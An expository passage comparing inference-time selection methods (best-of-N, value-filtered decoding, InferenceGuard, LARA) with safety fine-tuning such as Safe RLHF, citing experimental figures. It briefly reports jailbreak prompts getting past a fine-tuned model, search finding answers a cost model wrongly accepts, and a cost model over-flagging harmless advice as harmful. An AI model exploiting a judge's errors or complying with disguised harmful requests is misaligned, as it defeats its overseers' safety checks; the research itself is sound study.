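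Win rate also changes very little among the best answers. If quality comes in many grades, a system that always returns an answer from the true top tenth beats the base policy in 95% of comparisons, and one that always returns an answer from the top thousandth beats it in 99.95%. For the frightened user, that small gain could be the difference between a page that reads like a package insert and a good answer.

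### When the best candidate is still not good enough

A best-of-N system that falls back to a refusal when every draw is poor needs a way to detect that its best candidate is unacceptable. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't provide one, because its training uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would fit the annotators' choices equally well, so no particular score marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

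Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix this by letting annotators reject both answers. A score of zero then means an answer is as good as no answer. They also argue that on hard prompts, where p is close to zero, false acceptances become more common as N grows. If a batch contains no good answers, each extra bad one is another chance for the judge to give a positive score by mistake. A good answer might outscore the bad one, but good answers are rare on these prompts. The argument applies only while N is too small for good answers to appear regularly.

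Rho and Lee tested this with a small Gemma model that continued film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to measure true quality and counted positive reviews as acceptable. They trained the judge on simulated annotators' choices. Going from 1 draw to 32 raised false acceptances from 104 to 210, even though the average true quality also rose. Rho and Lee then drew the answers in two batches of 16 and used a threshold that increased with the number of draws. This cut false acceptances to 63, but the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepted fell from 95.4% to 65.7%.

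In a hospital, that stricter threshold would mean fewer bad answers and many more fallbacks. The exact rates would be different, since a cheerful film review is much easier to recognize than sound medical advice. More generally, Rho and Lee recommend that developers improve the model, for instance with more supervised fine-tuning, if annotators reject most of what it generates.

### Too few good answers to learn from

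The judge's accuracy, taken as given so far, depends partly on p, because developers often train a judge on answers sampled from the base policy. If p is 0.001, 10,000 samples contain about ten good answers. Splitting them into 5,000 random pairs would give about ten comparisons between a good answer and a bad one, and almost certainly none between two good ones. Good answers to easier prompts may help the judge, but it has very few examples of good answers to hard prompts.

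In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study judges for reinforcement learning. Ideally, this training reweights the base policy toward high-scoring answers, much as selection at inference does. In their model, a judge that ranks the best answers in the wrong order does little harm at first, but performance collapses as the weights favor high scores more strongly. A judge that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly does almost as well as a perfect one once the weights favor high scores moderately.

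Zhang and colleagues' judges were much less accurate on better answers. Each judge was a list of criteria that a language model checked one by one. Its preferences matched GPT-4.1's on 66% of answer pairs from a weaker model but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one. The researchers counted ties as errors, so 40% is not necessarily worse than guessing. Revising the criteria to separate excellent answers from very good ones raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to between 46% and 49%.

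Zhang and colleagues took the excellent answers from other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the base policy gave too few. Adding 5,000 answers from outside the base policy did not help an ordinary reward model in their tests, though other researchers have succeeded with millions. A developer can therefore train a better judge of rare answers with good examples from elsewhere, but the same examples can also train the base policy. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their base model on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to medical questions, its win rate against a stronger model rose from 10.8% to 25.8%.

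## Does checking partial answers avoid the cost?

The argument so far has assumed that the judge evaluates only finished answers. A system can also judge each step as the model generates it, keep the good steps and resample only the ones that fail. This is the strongest technical objection to premise 3, the claim that finding a rare answer by selection takes too much compute.

The agent that needs ten good actions in a row, with a 0.2 chance of each, succeeds in only about one whole attempt in ten million. With a perfect judge of single steps, it needs an average of five proposals for each step, or 50 in total. At 500 tokens a step, that is 25,000 tokens, compared with about 50 billion for sampling whole attempts until one succeeds.

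In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that checking partial answers can take far fewer model calls than rejection sampling. Their toy model writes D random binary digits, and only a string of zeros is acceptable. On average, rejection sampling calls the model D × 2^D times, while checking each digit as it is written takes 2D calls. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

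Judging steps also makes the judge's mistakes less damaging. Suppose the hospital's judge, which accepts 95% of good answers and 1% of bad ones, is just as accurate on single steps, and its mistakes are independent. If a fifth of proposed steps are good, about 96% of accepted steps are good, and all ten steps in an attempt are good about two-thirds of the time. If the same judge checked only whole attempts, about one accepted attempt in 100,000 would be good.

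### When the saving is large

How much a step judge reduces sampling depends on where in the answer the difficulty lies. With a perfect judge, a system that judges whole answers needs 1/p draws to get a good one. That number is the product of one factor for each step, and each factor is roughly the number of proposals the step needs. A system that judges each step needs the sum of these factors instead.

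For the frightened user, 1/p is 1,000. If the difficulty is spread evenly over ten steps of 50 tokens, each step needs about 2 proposals, so the system generates about 20 proposals, or 1,000 tokens. If the difficulty is all in the opening sentences, because the base policy almost never opens by asking which medicine it is, the system needs about 1,000 openings, or 50,000 tokens. That is a tenth of the tokens needed for 1,000 whole answers, but still 100 times as many as an ordinary reply uses. An operator might then do better to write the opening words and let the model continue.

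*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of coverage. Sequence-level coverage is the largest ratio of the target policy's probability for a whole answer to the base policy's. Action-level coverage is the largest such ratio for a single step. Even if no step has a ratio above 2, an answer of H steps can have a sequence-level ratio as high as 2^H.

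Checking partial answers therefore helps only if the base policy still proposes a good next step with fair probability at every point the system reaches. It also requires a judge that can predict how an unfinished answer will end, which can be as hard as the original task. Botta and colleagues give the example of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Checking a finished choice takes only addition, but a judge that could always tell whether a partial choice can still reach the total would solve the whole problem, for which no fast general method is known.

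### The value function

For language, the usual step judge is an estimate of the value function, the expected final score of an answer given the part written so far:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[r(x, y) | x, y₁…yₜ]

V is the expected value of r when the base policy writes the rest of the answer. If r is 1 for a good answer and 0 for any other, V is the probability that the base policy will turn this partial answer into a good one. Before the first token, V equals p.

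*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2024) describes two ways to train the estimate. In the simpler one, developers sample answers from the base policy, score each finished answer, and train a network to predict that score from every partial version of the answer. The other relies on the value of a partial answer being the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by the token's probability. It can therefore learn from answers that another model wrote.

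A system can use the estimate to reweight tokens or to discard them. Mudgal and colleagues multiply each token's probability by exp(λV), where V is the estimated value and λ sets how strongly it steers the output. They prove that this gives the best trade-off at each token between a higher value and a smaller KL divergence from the base policy. A system can instead discard every token whose value falls below a threshold and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged.

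Suppose the base policy chooses between two tokens. One has probability 0.9 and value 0.1, and the other has probability 0.1 and value 0.6. Reweighting with λ = 2 raises the better token from 10% to 23%, and λ = 10 raises it to 94%. A value threshold of 0.5 raises it to 100%. Multiplying by V itself raises it to 40%, which is its share among the base policy's good answers.

Mudgal and colleagues also tried a coarser method that draws K blocks of several tokens each, keeps the block with the highest value, and continues from there. It reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-N with as little as a tenth of the draws. It needs fewer draws because the eightfold limit on best-of-8 applies to each selection separately, so selecting at each of ten blocks can make an answer up to 8¹⁰, or about a billion, times as likely, even if the judge overrates that answer.

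### Value-filtered decoding

A recent safety method uses a threshold. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, wanted to make answers safer without altering the ones that would have been safe anyway. They train a small network on the base policy's internal activations to estimate V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe. Generation then works as follows:

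1. Draw one candidate for the next token and estimate V with that token added.
2. If the estimate is at least c, append the token.
3. Otherwise draw up to 39 more candidates and append the first one that reaches c.
4. If all 40 fail, append the one with the highest estimate.
5. Repeat until the answer ends.

If the values are exact, the filtered policy is at least as safe as the base policy on every prompt, and every partial answer it writes has a probability of at least c of ending safely. The proof assumes that some token always meets the threshold. When none of the 40 candidates meets it, the method continues with a token below the threshold instead of sending a refusal, and the guarantee no longer applies.

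The base policies included Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which their developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. For three sets of prompts, the table gives the percentage of answers that a language-model judge labeled safe. "Reweighting" is the exp(λV) method with the same value estimates, at a strength the researchers chose to make the comparison fair.

| Prompts | Base policy | Reweighting | Value filter |
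|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The filter also worked well when the researchers added random noise to the value estimates, since noise changes the outcome only for tokens near the threshold. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the labels both for training the value estimate and for measuring the results. The researchers agreed with its labels on 91.4% of a balanced sample of 280 answers, so the filter may partly have learned to favor answers that the model wrongly approves.

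As the filter went from its most lenient to its strictest setting on HH-RLHF, the share of safe answers rose from 83% to 96% and the share of helpful ones fell from 50% to 42%. Some of the drop in helpfulness is intended, because the helpfulness judge counted instructions for a crime as helpful if the user had asked for them.

The filter took little compute. On HH-RLHF, the method generated about 69 tokens a second at the most lenient setting and 45 at the strictest. These results are good evidence that step-level selection works when the base policy already gives a safe answer about eight times in ten. They don't cover cases where acceptable answers are rare, although the fallback rates are suggestive. At the strictest setting on HH-RLHF, the method fell back in about 70% of responses, and raising the number of candidates from 10 to 80 made no real difference. In those places, acceptable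 tokens were either missing or too rare to appear in 80 draws.

### A guarantee that depends on p

Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on needless interventions, meaning cases where the filter rejects a token in an answer that would have ended safely. In this subsection, p is the probability that the base policy gives a safe answer, which may be much higher than the probability of a good one. For a single prompt, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

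c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

The proof tracks the odds against a safe ending, (1 − V)/V, as the answer grows. These odds start at (1 − p)/p and, among answers that end safely, stay the same on average from one token to the next. A nonnegative quantity with this property seldom rises far above its starting value, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the odds ever reach (1 − c)/c, the level at which the filter intervenes.

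With c = 0.2, the limit is about 5% when p = 0.84, 25% when p = 0.5, and 100% when p = 0.2. Whenever p is no greater than c, the formula gives 100% or more, which is no limit. With c still at 0.2 and p = 0.001, it gives about 25,000%. To bring that down to 5%, the operator would have to lower c to about 1 in 20,000, and the filter would then guarantee only a 1 in 20,000 chance of a safe ending.

Real value estimates contain errors, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold c from data. They take held-out answers that ended safely, record the lowest estimated value in each, and set c so that only a chosen share of these answers would have fallen below it. This works for any estimator, however poor, but it needs a supply of acceptable answers from the base policy. Between 79% and 86% of their 1,000 held-out answers were safe, depending on the dataset. If p were 0.001, only about one of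 the 1,000 would be safe.

The assumption that some token always meets the threshold also becomes doubtful. The values after the first token must average p, so tokens with a value of at least c have a total probability of at most p/c. With p = 0.001 and c = 0.2, this limit is 0.5%, and 40 candidates would include such a token at most 18% of the time.

The fallback could still produce a good answer if the values were exact. In the ten-step task, 40 proposals for a step almost certainly include a good one. Good proposals have higher values than bad ones, so choosing the highest value selects a good one even if every value is far below c. But it is difficult to learn values accurate enough to rank such candidates.

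### Why the value is nearly flat when good endings are rare

In the ten-step task, V starts at about 0.0000001. A good first step raises it to 0.0000005, and a bad one lowers it to zero. After five good steps it is still 0.0003, and it reaches 0.2 only after the ninth. Reweighting by exp(λV) with λ = 10 would favor a good first step over a bad one by about five parts in a million. A threshold of 0.1 on V would reject every step, good or bad, until the ninth.

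The same holds for language. The values of the base policy's partial answers average p at every length, so if p is 0.001, at most 1% of its answers ever reach a value of 0.1. The estimated value would be close to zero for almost every partial answer the system checked.

Part of the reason is that V measures how well the base policy would finish, and the steered system might finish much better. "Which medicine is it?" could be an excellent start to a reply and still have a low value, because the base policy usually follows it with text that reads like a package insert. A judge could instead accept any partial answer that *some* continuation would make good, which is how Botta and colleagues define a perfect step judge. But such a judge would accept nearly everything, because in ordinary language a writer can correct almost any opening, even "Yes, stop", in the next sentence.

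The ratios between values contain the information a system needs. Multiplying by V itself would work in the ten-step task, because a good first step has a positive value and a bad one has a value of zero. But a network trained on samples from the base policy would have to learn to distinguish 0.0000005 from zero. Collecting even 100 successes would take about a billion attempts.

Einbinder and colleagues trained their estimator on 5,000 prompts with 16 to 24 sampled answers each, or 80,000 to 120,000 answers in total. Roughly one answer in six was unsafe, and even at that rate the researchers gave unsafe answers more weight in training to make up for their scarcity. If only one answer in a thousand were good, the same amount of sampling would yield about 80 to 120 good answers, spread across the 5,000 prompts.

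Rohatgi and colleagues show that the usual measures of a value estimate's accuracy are too weak here. No efficient method can sample well in general if the only guarantee is a small absolute error in V, or a small relative error averaged over the base policy's own answers. Their positive results require the estimate to be within a constant factor of the true value, either for every partial answer or on average over the answers that the target policy would give. When good answers are rare, the training data contain few of the answers that the target policy would give.

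A developer can avoid this problem if people or programs can recognize a good step without knowing how the base policy would continue. A program can check whether a line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines without being trained on a billion sampled proofs. A pharmacist could likewise label sentences as accurate or inaccurate. But a reply made only of accurate sentences can still read like a package insert, and whether it is kind and usable depends on how the sentences fit together.

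### How step-by-step rules distort the output

The simplest step judges are fixed rules that block any token that would make an acceptable answer impossible. Developers use these rules to make models produce valid computer code or data formats. The output always obeys the rules, but its distribution can be very different from what filtering whole answers would give.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with an example adapted from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A model writes five binary digits at random, and the rule allows only 00000 and strings that start with 1. These 17 strings are equally likely, so rejection sampling would return 00000 one time in 17. A mask allows either digit at the start, so the model starts with 0 half the time. The mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0, so the system returns 00000 half the time.

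The mask lets the model enter a branch in which almost every continuation is forbidden, then forces it to take the only one left. Park and colleagues found that text produced this way can be grammatical but improbable under the model, and therefore of low quality. A safety mask could fail the same way if it blocks any wording that tells the frightened user to stop taking the medicine. The base policy might begin "You should stop", which is still allowed. The mask would then remove "taking", and the most likely word left might be "worrying".

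The correction is a value function for the rule, which gives the probability that the model will produce valid text if it continues without the constraint. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this "expected future grammaticality". In the example, the value is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. Multiplying each first digit's probability by its value gives odds of 1 to 16 for 0 against 1, so 00000 gets its correct share of 1/17.

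Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates these probabilities during use. It starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them as it finds continuations that break the rule. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that ASAp still distorts the distribution because it generates each sample with a mask. Its method uses rejection sampling, which is exact, and saves effort by never resampling a beginning it knows is a dead end. Both methods discover dead ends only by sampling them, which takes longest when nearly every path is a dead end.

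### Going back to fix an earlier step

A system can also leave a bad branch by erasing part of the answer. In Botta and colleagues' version, a judge checks the text after each token. When the judge predicts an error, the system deletes the last few tokens, replaces them with the base policy's most likely ones, and continues.

They tested the idea on a small model they had trained to balance brackets, starting from unfinished strings where it tended to make its next mistake. It completed 33% of them correctly. Erasing one token before continuing raised this to 37%, and erasing eight raised it to 79%. Every unfinished string had a correct completion, but the model was unlikely to generate it from there. Erasing more tokens returned the model to a point where good continuations were common again.

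The gains were smaller on more realistic work. The researchers asked CodeLlama, a programming model, to write test cases for a simple function. Backtracking raised the share of distinct, correct test cases from 66.0% to 71.4%. With a judge that gave random scores, the share was 66.3%, so the improvement came from the judge's predictions, not the extra sampling.

Rohatgi and colleagues give a reason to backtrack even when the judge is quite accurate. If the system never revisits a choice, small errors in the same direction add up. Suppose a model picks each token from a, b and c at random, and an answer is acceptable if it contains no c. If the judge overrates every partial answer that ends in a by 10%, the system picks a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice in an answer of 100 tokens, but an answer of 10,000 tokens would contain about 5,240 a's, while an unbiased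 system would almost never produce more than 5,200.

VGB treats writing as a random walk on a tree in which each partial answer branches into its possible continuations. From any partial answer, the walk can add a token, with weight equal to the token's probability times the estimated value of the resulting text, or delete the last token, with weight equal to the estimated value of the current text. If the final scores are exact and every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, the finished answers follow the target distribution as closely as desired, however long they are.

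The number of moves VGB needs for this accuracy grows with the cube of the answer's length, or with its square in an improved version, whereas ordinary generation takes one move per token. For 100 tokens, even the improved version needs on the order of 10,000 moves. That is a lot of computation for a chat reply, but far less than the exponential amount required when only whole answers are judged. In one test, a small Qwen model had to write sentences without the letter "e", and GPT-4o-mini rated the results as more coherent with VGB than with a simple mask. *AdapTrack* (2025) applies a related idea to code, and backtracks more readily when the rule has blocked more of the model's probability.

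Backtracking is useful if the base policy is likely to propose a better continuation from a slightly earlier point. Suppose the reply to the frightened user begins "Yes, stop" and the judge correctly predicts a bad ending. The system can erase those words and start again, but the base policy will probably propose another "Yes, stop", a refusal or the first line of a package insert.

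## How do frozen models steered by a learned cost model compare with fine-tuned ones?

When good answers are rare, the methods described so far need a great many samples, an unusually accurate judge, or both. Fine-tuning also takes a lot of resources, so it helps to compare the two approaches on the same task. Experiments by Ji et al. and Chittepu et al. allow this comparison, because each steers frozen models with a learned cost model and also tests a model trained with Safe RLHF.

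### Training under a cost budget

An annotator choosing one overall winner must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge the two separately. The annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

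The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from the harm rankings and from "safe" and "unsafe" labels. The labels fixed the zero point of its scores, so a positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means harmless.

Reinforcement learning then raised the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit. The training score was the reward minus λ times the cost. λ rose when the average cost exceeded the limit, which gave harm more weight, and fell when the cost dropped back below it. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ, and none balanced the two goals as well as the adjusted λ did.

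This training ran for three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, which had instruction training but no dedicated safety training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that succeeded to the training set. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of those from the final model, Beaver-v3. Human evaluators also found Beaver-v3 more helpful, by a margin equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons.

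These averages alone do not show that fine-tuning was necessary. If every prompt were equally hard, a perfect judge choosing among six of Alpaca-7B's answers would find a harmless one 97.8% of the time. But some prompts are much harder than others, and the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds was not a perfect judge. It classified 85.8% of test answers correctly.

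### A budget that runs down as the model writes

Ji and colleagues wanted to keep every answer within a safety budget without changing the model's weights. Their method, InferenceGuard, uses beam search, which extends many partial answers in parallel and keeps the best ones. It also keeps a running balance for each partial answer:

1. Start with a balance of 10, and subtract the predicted safety cost of each token as the model writes it.
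2. Draw 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
3. Give a large fixed penalty to any continuation that has used up its balance or seems likely to. Rank the others by their expected final reward.
4. If all of them fail, draw a second batch. This time, penalize every token that appeared at the same position in the failed batch.
5. Keep the best 32 and extend them in the same way, up to 128 tokens.

The predictions in step 3 come from a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that takes as input the base policy's internal activations and the remaining balance. The balance matters because an answer that has already used 9 of its 10 points has much less room for a risky sentence than one that has used none. One part of the critic predicts whether the finished answer will stay within budget, and the other predicts how well the answer will do the task. Ji and colleagues trained the critic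 on five sampled answers to each of 37,400 prompts.

A running balance also works better than a fixed penalty. Ji and colleagues drew 500 answers from Alpaca-7B and ranked them by reward minus five times the cost. The top-ranked answer was within budget for 52.2% of prompts, with an average reward of 6.04. When they used the balance instead, these figures rose to 65.7% and 7.78. The fixed penalty produced a lower average cost, −1.27 compared with 0.42, but it penalized even answers already well within budget. A high reward could also outweigh the penalty on an answer over budget.

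The table gives results on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. In this table, best-of-N and beam search both use the balance. Beaver-7B-v3 is the model that Dai and colleagues call Beaver-v3.

| Base policy | Method | Within budget | Average reward | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | One answer | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best-of-500 | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B | Beam search, 128 candidates | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 |
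| Alpaca-7B | Beam search, 256 candidates | 61.8% | 8.69 | 82 |
| Alpaca-7B | ARGS with the cost model | 81.6% | 0.19 | 78 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | One answer | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Best-of-100 | 97.2% | 8.55 | 40 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

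The researchers used V100 processors, which are several generations old, so the ratios between the times matter more than the seconds themselves.

Best-of-500 did much worse than the average success rate for single answers would suggest. If every prompt had a 29.5% chance of an answer within budget, ten draws would find one 97% of the time. But the chance varies so much from prompt to prompt that 34.3% of prompts still had none after 500 draws, down only from 39.9% after 200. If that trend continued, halving the remaining failures would take about 60 times as many draws, or more than two hours per answer on the same hardware.

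ARGS ("alignment as reward-guided search") steers a model token by token, always picking the highest-scoring next token. Guided by the cost model, it kept 81.6% of answers within budget, but its average reward fell almost to zero. Many answers were very short, and some barely made sense. When a user asked how to attack a bank's computers and profit from the panic, one answer began "There has yet, to date, been nobody who has demonstrated any knowledge". This answer is harmless but useless to the user, and a plain refusal would be clearer.

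### The retry changes what the model proposes

The second batch in step 4 seems to account for most of InferenceGuard's advantage. Without the critic, InferenceGuard is close to ordinary beam search with the balance, except that it can retry and avoid tokens from the failed batch. With 128 candidates each, beam search kept 58.9% of Alpaca-7B's answers within budget, and InferenceGuard without the critic kept 88.1%. Doubling beam search's candidates gained only three percentage points and took longer than the retry. Adding the critic to InferenceGuard also gained about three points.

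The retry matters for premise 1, which holds that a constraint only selects among the base policy's proposals, because it changes those proposals. Suppose all 128 openings to the frightened user's question begin with "Yes", "You" or "I", and all fail. The second batch avoids starting with those words, so "Which", the start of a question about the medicine, might go from very unlikely to fairly common. Ordinary best-of-128 sampling can make an answer at most 128 times as likely, but this limit does not apply to a system that removes the most probable openings.

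The retry cannot identify which tokens caused the failure, so it penalizes harmless words along with harmful ones, and the model then has to find other wording. This may explain some of the odd phrasing in InferenceGuard's answers. In reply to the question about attacking a bank, one version produced the warning that "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality". The average reward was also lower than with beam search, at 7.08 compared with 8.29.

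The experiment counts both for and against the argument. Selecting among ordinary samples left more than a third of prompts without an acceptable answer, much as premise 3 predicts. But a crude change to the proposals fixed most of those failures in about a minute per answer, without training the base policy.

### What "almost surely safe" means

Ji and colleagues also prove that their approach can keep answers within budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. In the theorem, any answer that goes over budget has an infinite cost. A policy that gave such an answer with any positive probability would have an infinite expected cost, so a policy with a finite expected cost never goes over budget.

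The proof is correct, but the theorem assumes that the best policy has a finite cost, which means that some policy never goes over budget. This is a mild assumption, since a system could refuse every request. But the theorem doesn't show that a search with 128 candidates will find such a policy's answers when the base policy seldom proposes them. On Alpaca-7B, the search went over budget on about 9% of prompts.

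An operator could get the same guarantee by replacing every over-budget answer with a fallback refusal. If the cost model correctly identifies those answers, the table shows that users would get the fallback 34% of the time with best-of-500 on Alpaca-7B, 9% with InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B, and never in this test with InferenceGuard on Beaver-7B-v3.

### Tuned and untuned starting points

A single answer from Beaver-7B-v3 was within the safety budget more often than the best of 500 answers from Alpaca-7B, and it took less than a hundredth of the time. This result favors safety training over simple selection.

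InferenceGuard kept 91.0% of Alpaca-7B's answers within budget, 15 percentage points more than Beaver-7B-v3 on its own, with a slightly higher average reward. This is the strongest result in the experiment against the claim that fine-tuning is necessary. The steered model took about 60 times as long per answer, which might be acceptable for a weekly report but probably not for a frightened user waiting for a reply.

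Combining fine-tuning with inference-time search worked best. With the fine-tuned Beaver-7B-v3 as the base policy, InferenceGuard kept every answer within budget, took little more than half as long as it did with Alpaca-7B, and reached a much higher average reward. Fine-tuning had already made acceptable answers common, so far less searching was needed. Even best-of-100 on Beaver-7B-v3 did better than InferenceGuard on the untuned Alpaca-7B.

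### A price for harm

Chittepu and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), applies the constraint from Safe RLHF to a frozen model. It starts from the same kind of problem:

maximize E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c] ≤ τ

As before, r is the reward, c is the cost, and τ is the budget for the average cost. The standard way to handle such a limit is to charge a price λ for every unit of cost above it. The objective becomes

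E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ(E[c] − τ) = E[r − λc] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λτ

The last term does not depend on the policy. For any fixed λ, this is therefore the ordinary RLHF objective with r − λc in place of r, and the best policy is

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r − λc)/β)

If the average cost under this policy is above τ, λ is too low, and if the average cost is below τ while λ is above zero, λ is too high. At the right λ, the average cost equals τ, unless the budget is so loose that λ can be zero.

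Suppose one answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. When λ is 0.4, their scores are 4.2 and 4, so the riskier answer scores higher. Raising λ to 0.6 changes the scores to 3.8 and 4, which puts the safer answer ahead. At the optimum, λ is also the rate at which the objective improves as the budget is loosened slightly, which is why economists call it a shadow price.

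The derivation assumes that some policy can get the average cost strictly below τ while giving no probability to answers that the base policy cannot produce. Chittepu and colleagues show what happens as that becomes difficult. They used Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20 and lowered τ step by step. A lower cost means a safer answer:

| Budget (τ) | Price of harm (λ) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
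| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.6 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.7 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | infeasible |

Lowering the budget from −4 to −4.5 raised the weight on cost nearly thirtyfold, to 17.4. An answer then needs 17.4 extra points of reward to make up for one extra point of cost, so helpfulness hardly affects the choice. At −5, no weight is high enough to meet the budget, because too few of the candidates have a cost that low.

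The last row shows a limit on what 20 draws per prompt can achieve, and 1,000 draws might well meet the same budget. With 20 draws, always picking the safest answer gives the lowest possible average cost. More draws would lower that minimum, though slowly if safer answers are rare. A price rise this steep is an early sign that the base policy is running out of suitable answers.

### The same cost model in training and in selection

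Chittepu and colleagues then compared selection with fine-tuning. They instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to produce the base policy for every method. For Safe RLHF, they trained this policy further using their reward and cost models. For best-of-20, they left it frozen and used the same two models to choose among its answers. This comparison is cleaner than Ji and colleagues' because both methods share a starting model and the same reward and cost models.

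They also tested SafeDPO, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without reinforcement learning. According to *BSO* (2026), when annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO reverses the preference so that the safe answer is the preferred one. It also adds a margin to pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe answer.

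With these small models, choosing among 20 answers from a frozen model worked roughly as well as fine-tuning with SafeDPO and worse than fine-tuning with Safe RLHF. On 1,024 test prompts, Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, both when judged by the original Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models and when judged by GPT-4o-mini. According to the reward and cost models, best-of-20 with the calibrated cost penalty was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. According to GPT-4o-mini, the two were about equal.

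The token-level methods did worse. In the first evaluation, all of them were less helpful but more harmless than a single answer from the base policy. ARGS was among the weakest, probably because it scores unfinished answers with a reward model trained on finished ones. The controlled decoding method of Mudgal and colleagues, which learns a value function for partial answers, was the strongest of this group in GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

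GPT-4o-mini's scores for best-of-20 barely changed whether λ, the weight on harm, was 0, 0.6 or 2, which raises a doubt about the cost model too. Chittepu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized models, and suggest that it mostly rated overall quality. That may be right, but the cost model may also have been responding to differences that have little effect on other judges' ratings.

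The comparison leaves out the compute used for training. Chittepu and colleagues used four A100s to train Safe RLHF, two for SafeDPO, and two for the reward and cost models. Best-of-20 avoids only the policy training and generates 19 extra answers per query, so which approach uses less compute overall depends on how many queries the system will serve. The researchers also ran a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, to check that the calibrated price kept it within budget, but they did not compare it with fine-tuned models.

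### How far to trust the cost model

Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and measure the results. The 100% for Beaver-7B-v3 means that the search always found an answer that this cost model accepted. A search through hundreds of candidates is likely to find answers that the model wrongly accepts, and an evaluation with the same model cannot reveal those mistakes. The reward figures have the same weakness.

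*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labeled answers. The model flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. In one example, it gave a high harm score to the advice that someone without a lockpick should call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues attribute these errors to training the model on comparisons between answers. When annotators rank two harmless answers, the model learns to give one of them a higher cost, and with many answers per prompt, these comparisons greatly outnumber the safety labels.

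These results imply an accuracy of about 58%, which is hard to reconcile with the 85.8% that Dai and colleagues reported. Pandit and colleagues were also promoting their own cost model, which is a reason for some caution about the result. If it is even partly right, the base policies proposed more safe answers than Ji and colleagues' figures suggest, and best-of-500 sometimes failed because the judge rejected safe answers. A better judge could then improve selection a good deal without changing the base policy.

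Pandit and colleagues also had a human expert review best-of-10 results on 80 prompts for two fine-tuned models. One was trained with Safe RLHF and the other with their own variant, which uses their cost model and a fixed penalty for going over budget. With the first model, 49 of the 80 chosen answers were safe and 44 were both safe and helpful. With the second, 76 were safe and 73 were both safe and helpful. Better training therefore made a large difference even when both systems could choose among ten answers. Pandit and colleagues expect safety training to help selection by improving coverage.

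The same work shows that fine-tuning can fail on unfamiliar prompts. The Safe RLHF model gave 98 unsafe answers, as classified by Pandit and colleagues' cost model, on 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training. Dai and colleagues had measured an unsafe rate of 2.45% on their own evaluation prompts. This gap is a good reason to follow Dai and colleagues' recommendation to combine fine-tuning with checks before and after generation.

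### How untuned the untuned models were

The frozen models in these comparisons had all been fine-tuned already. Alpaca-7B was trained on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, and Chittepu and colleagues trained their base policies on the same dataset. This training teaches a model to answer questions, so it had probably made acceptable answers much more common. The experiments therefore can't show how well selection would work on a model with no fine-tuning.

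Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B partly because it could give both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt. Nearly half of its answers were harmless before any safety training, which makes it a favorable starting point for selection.

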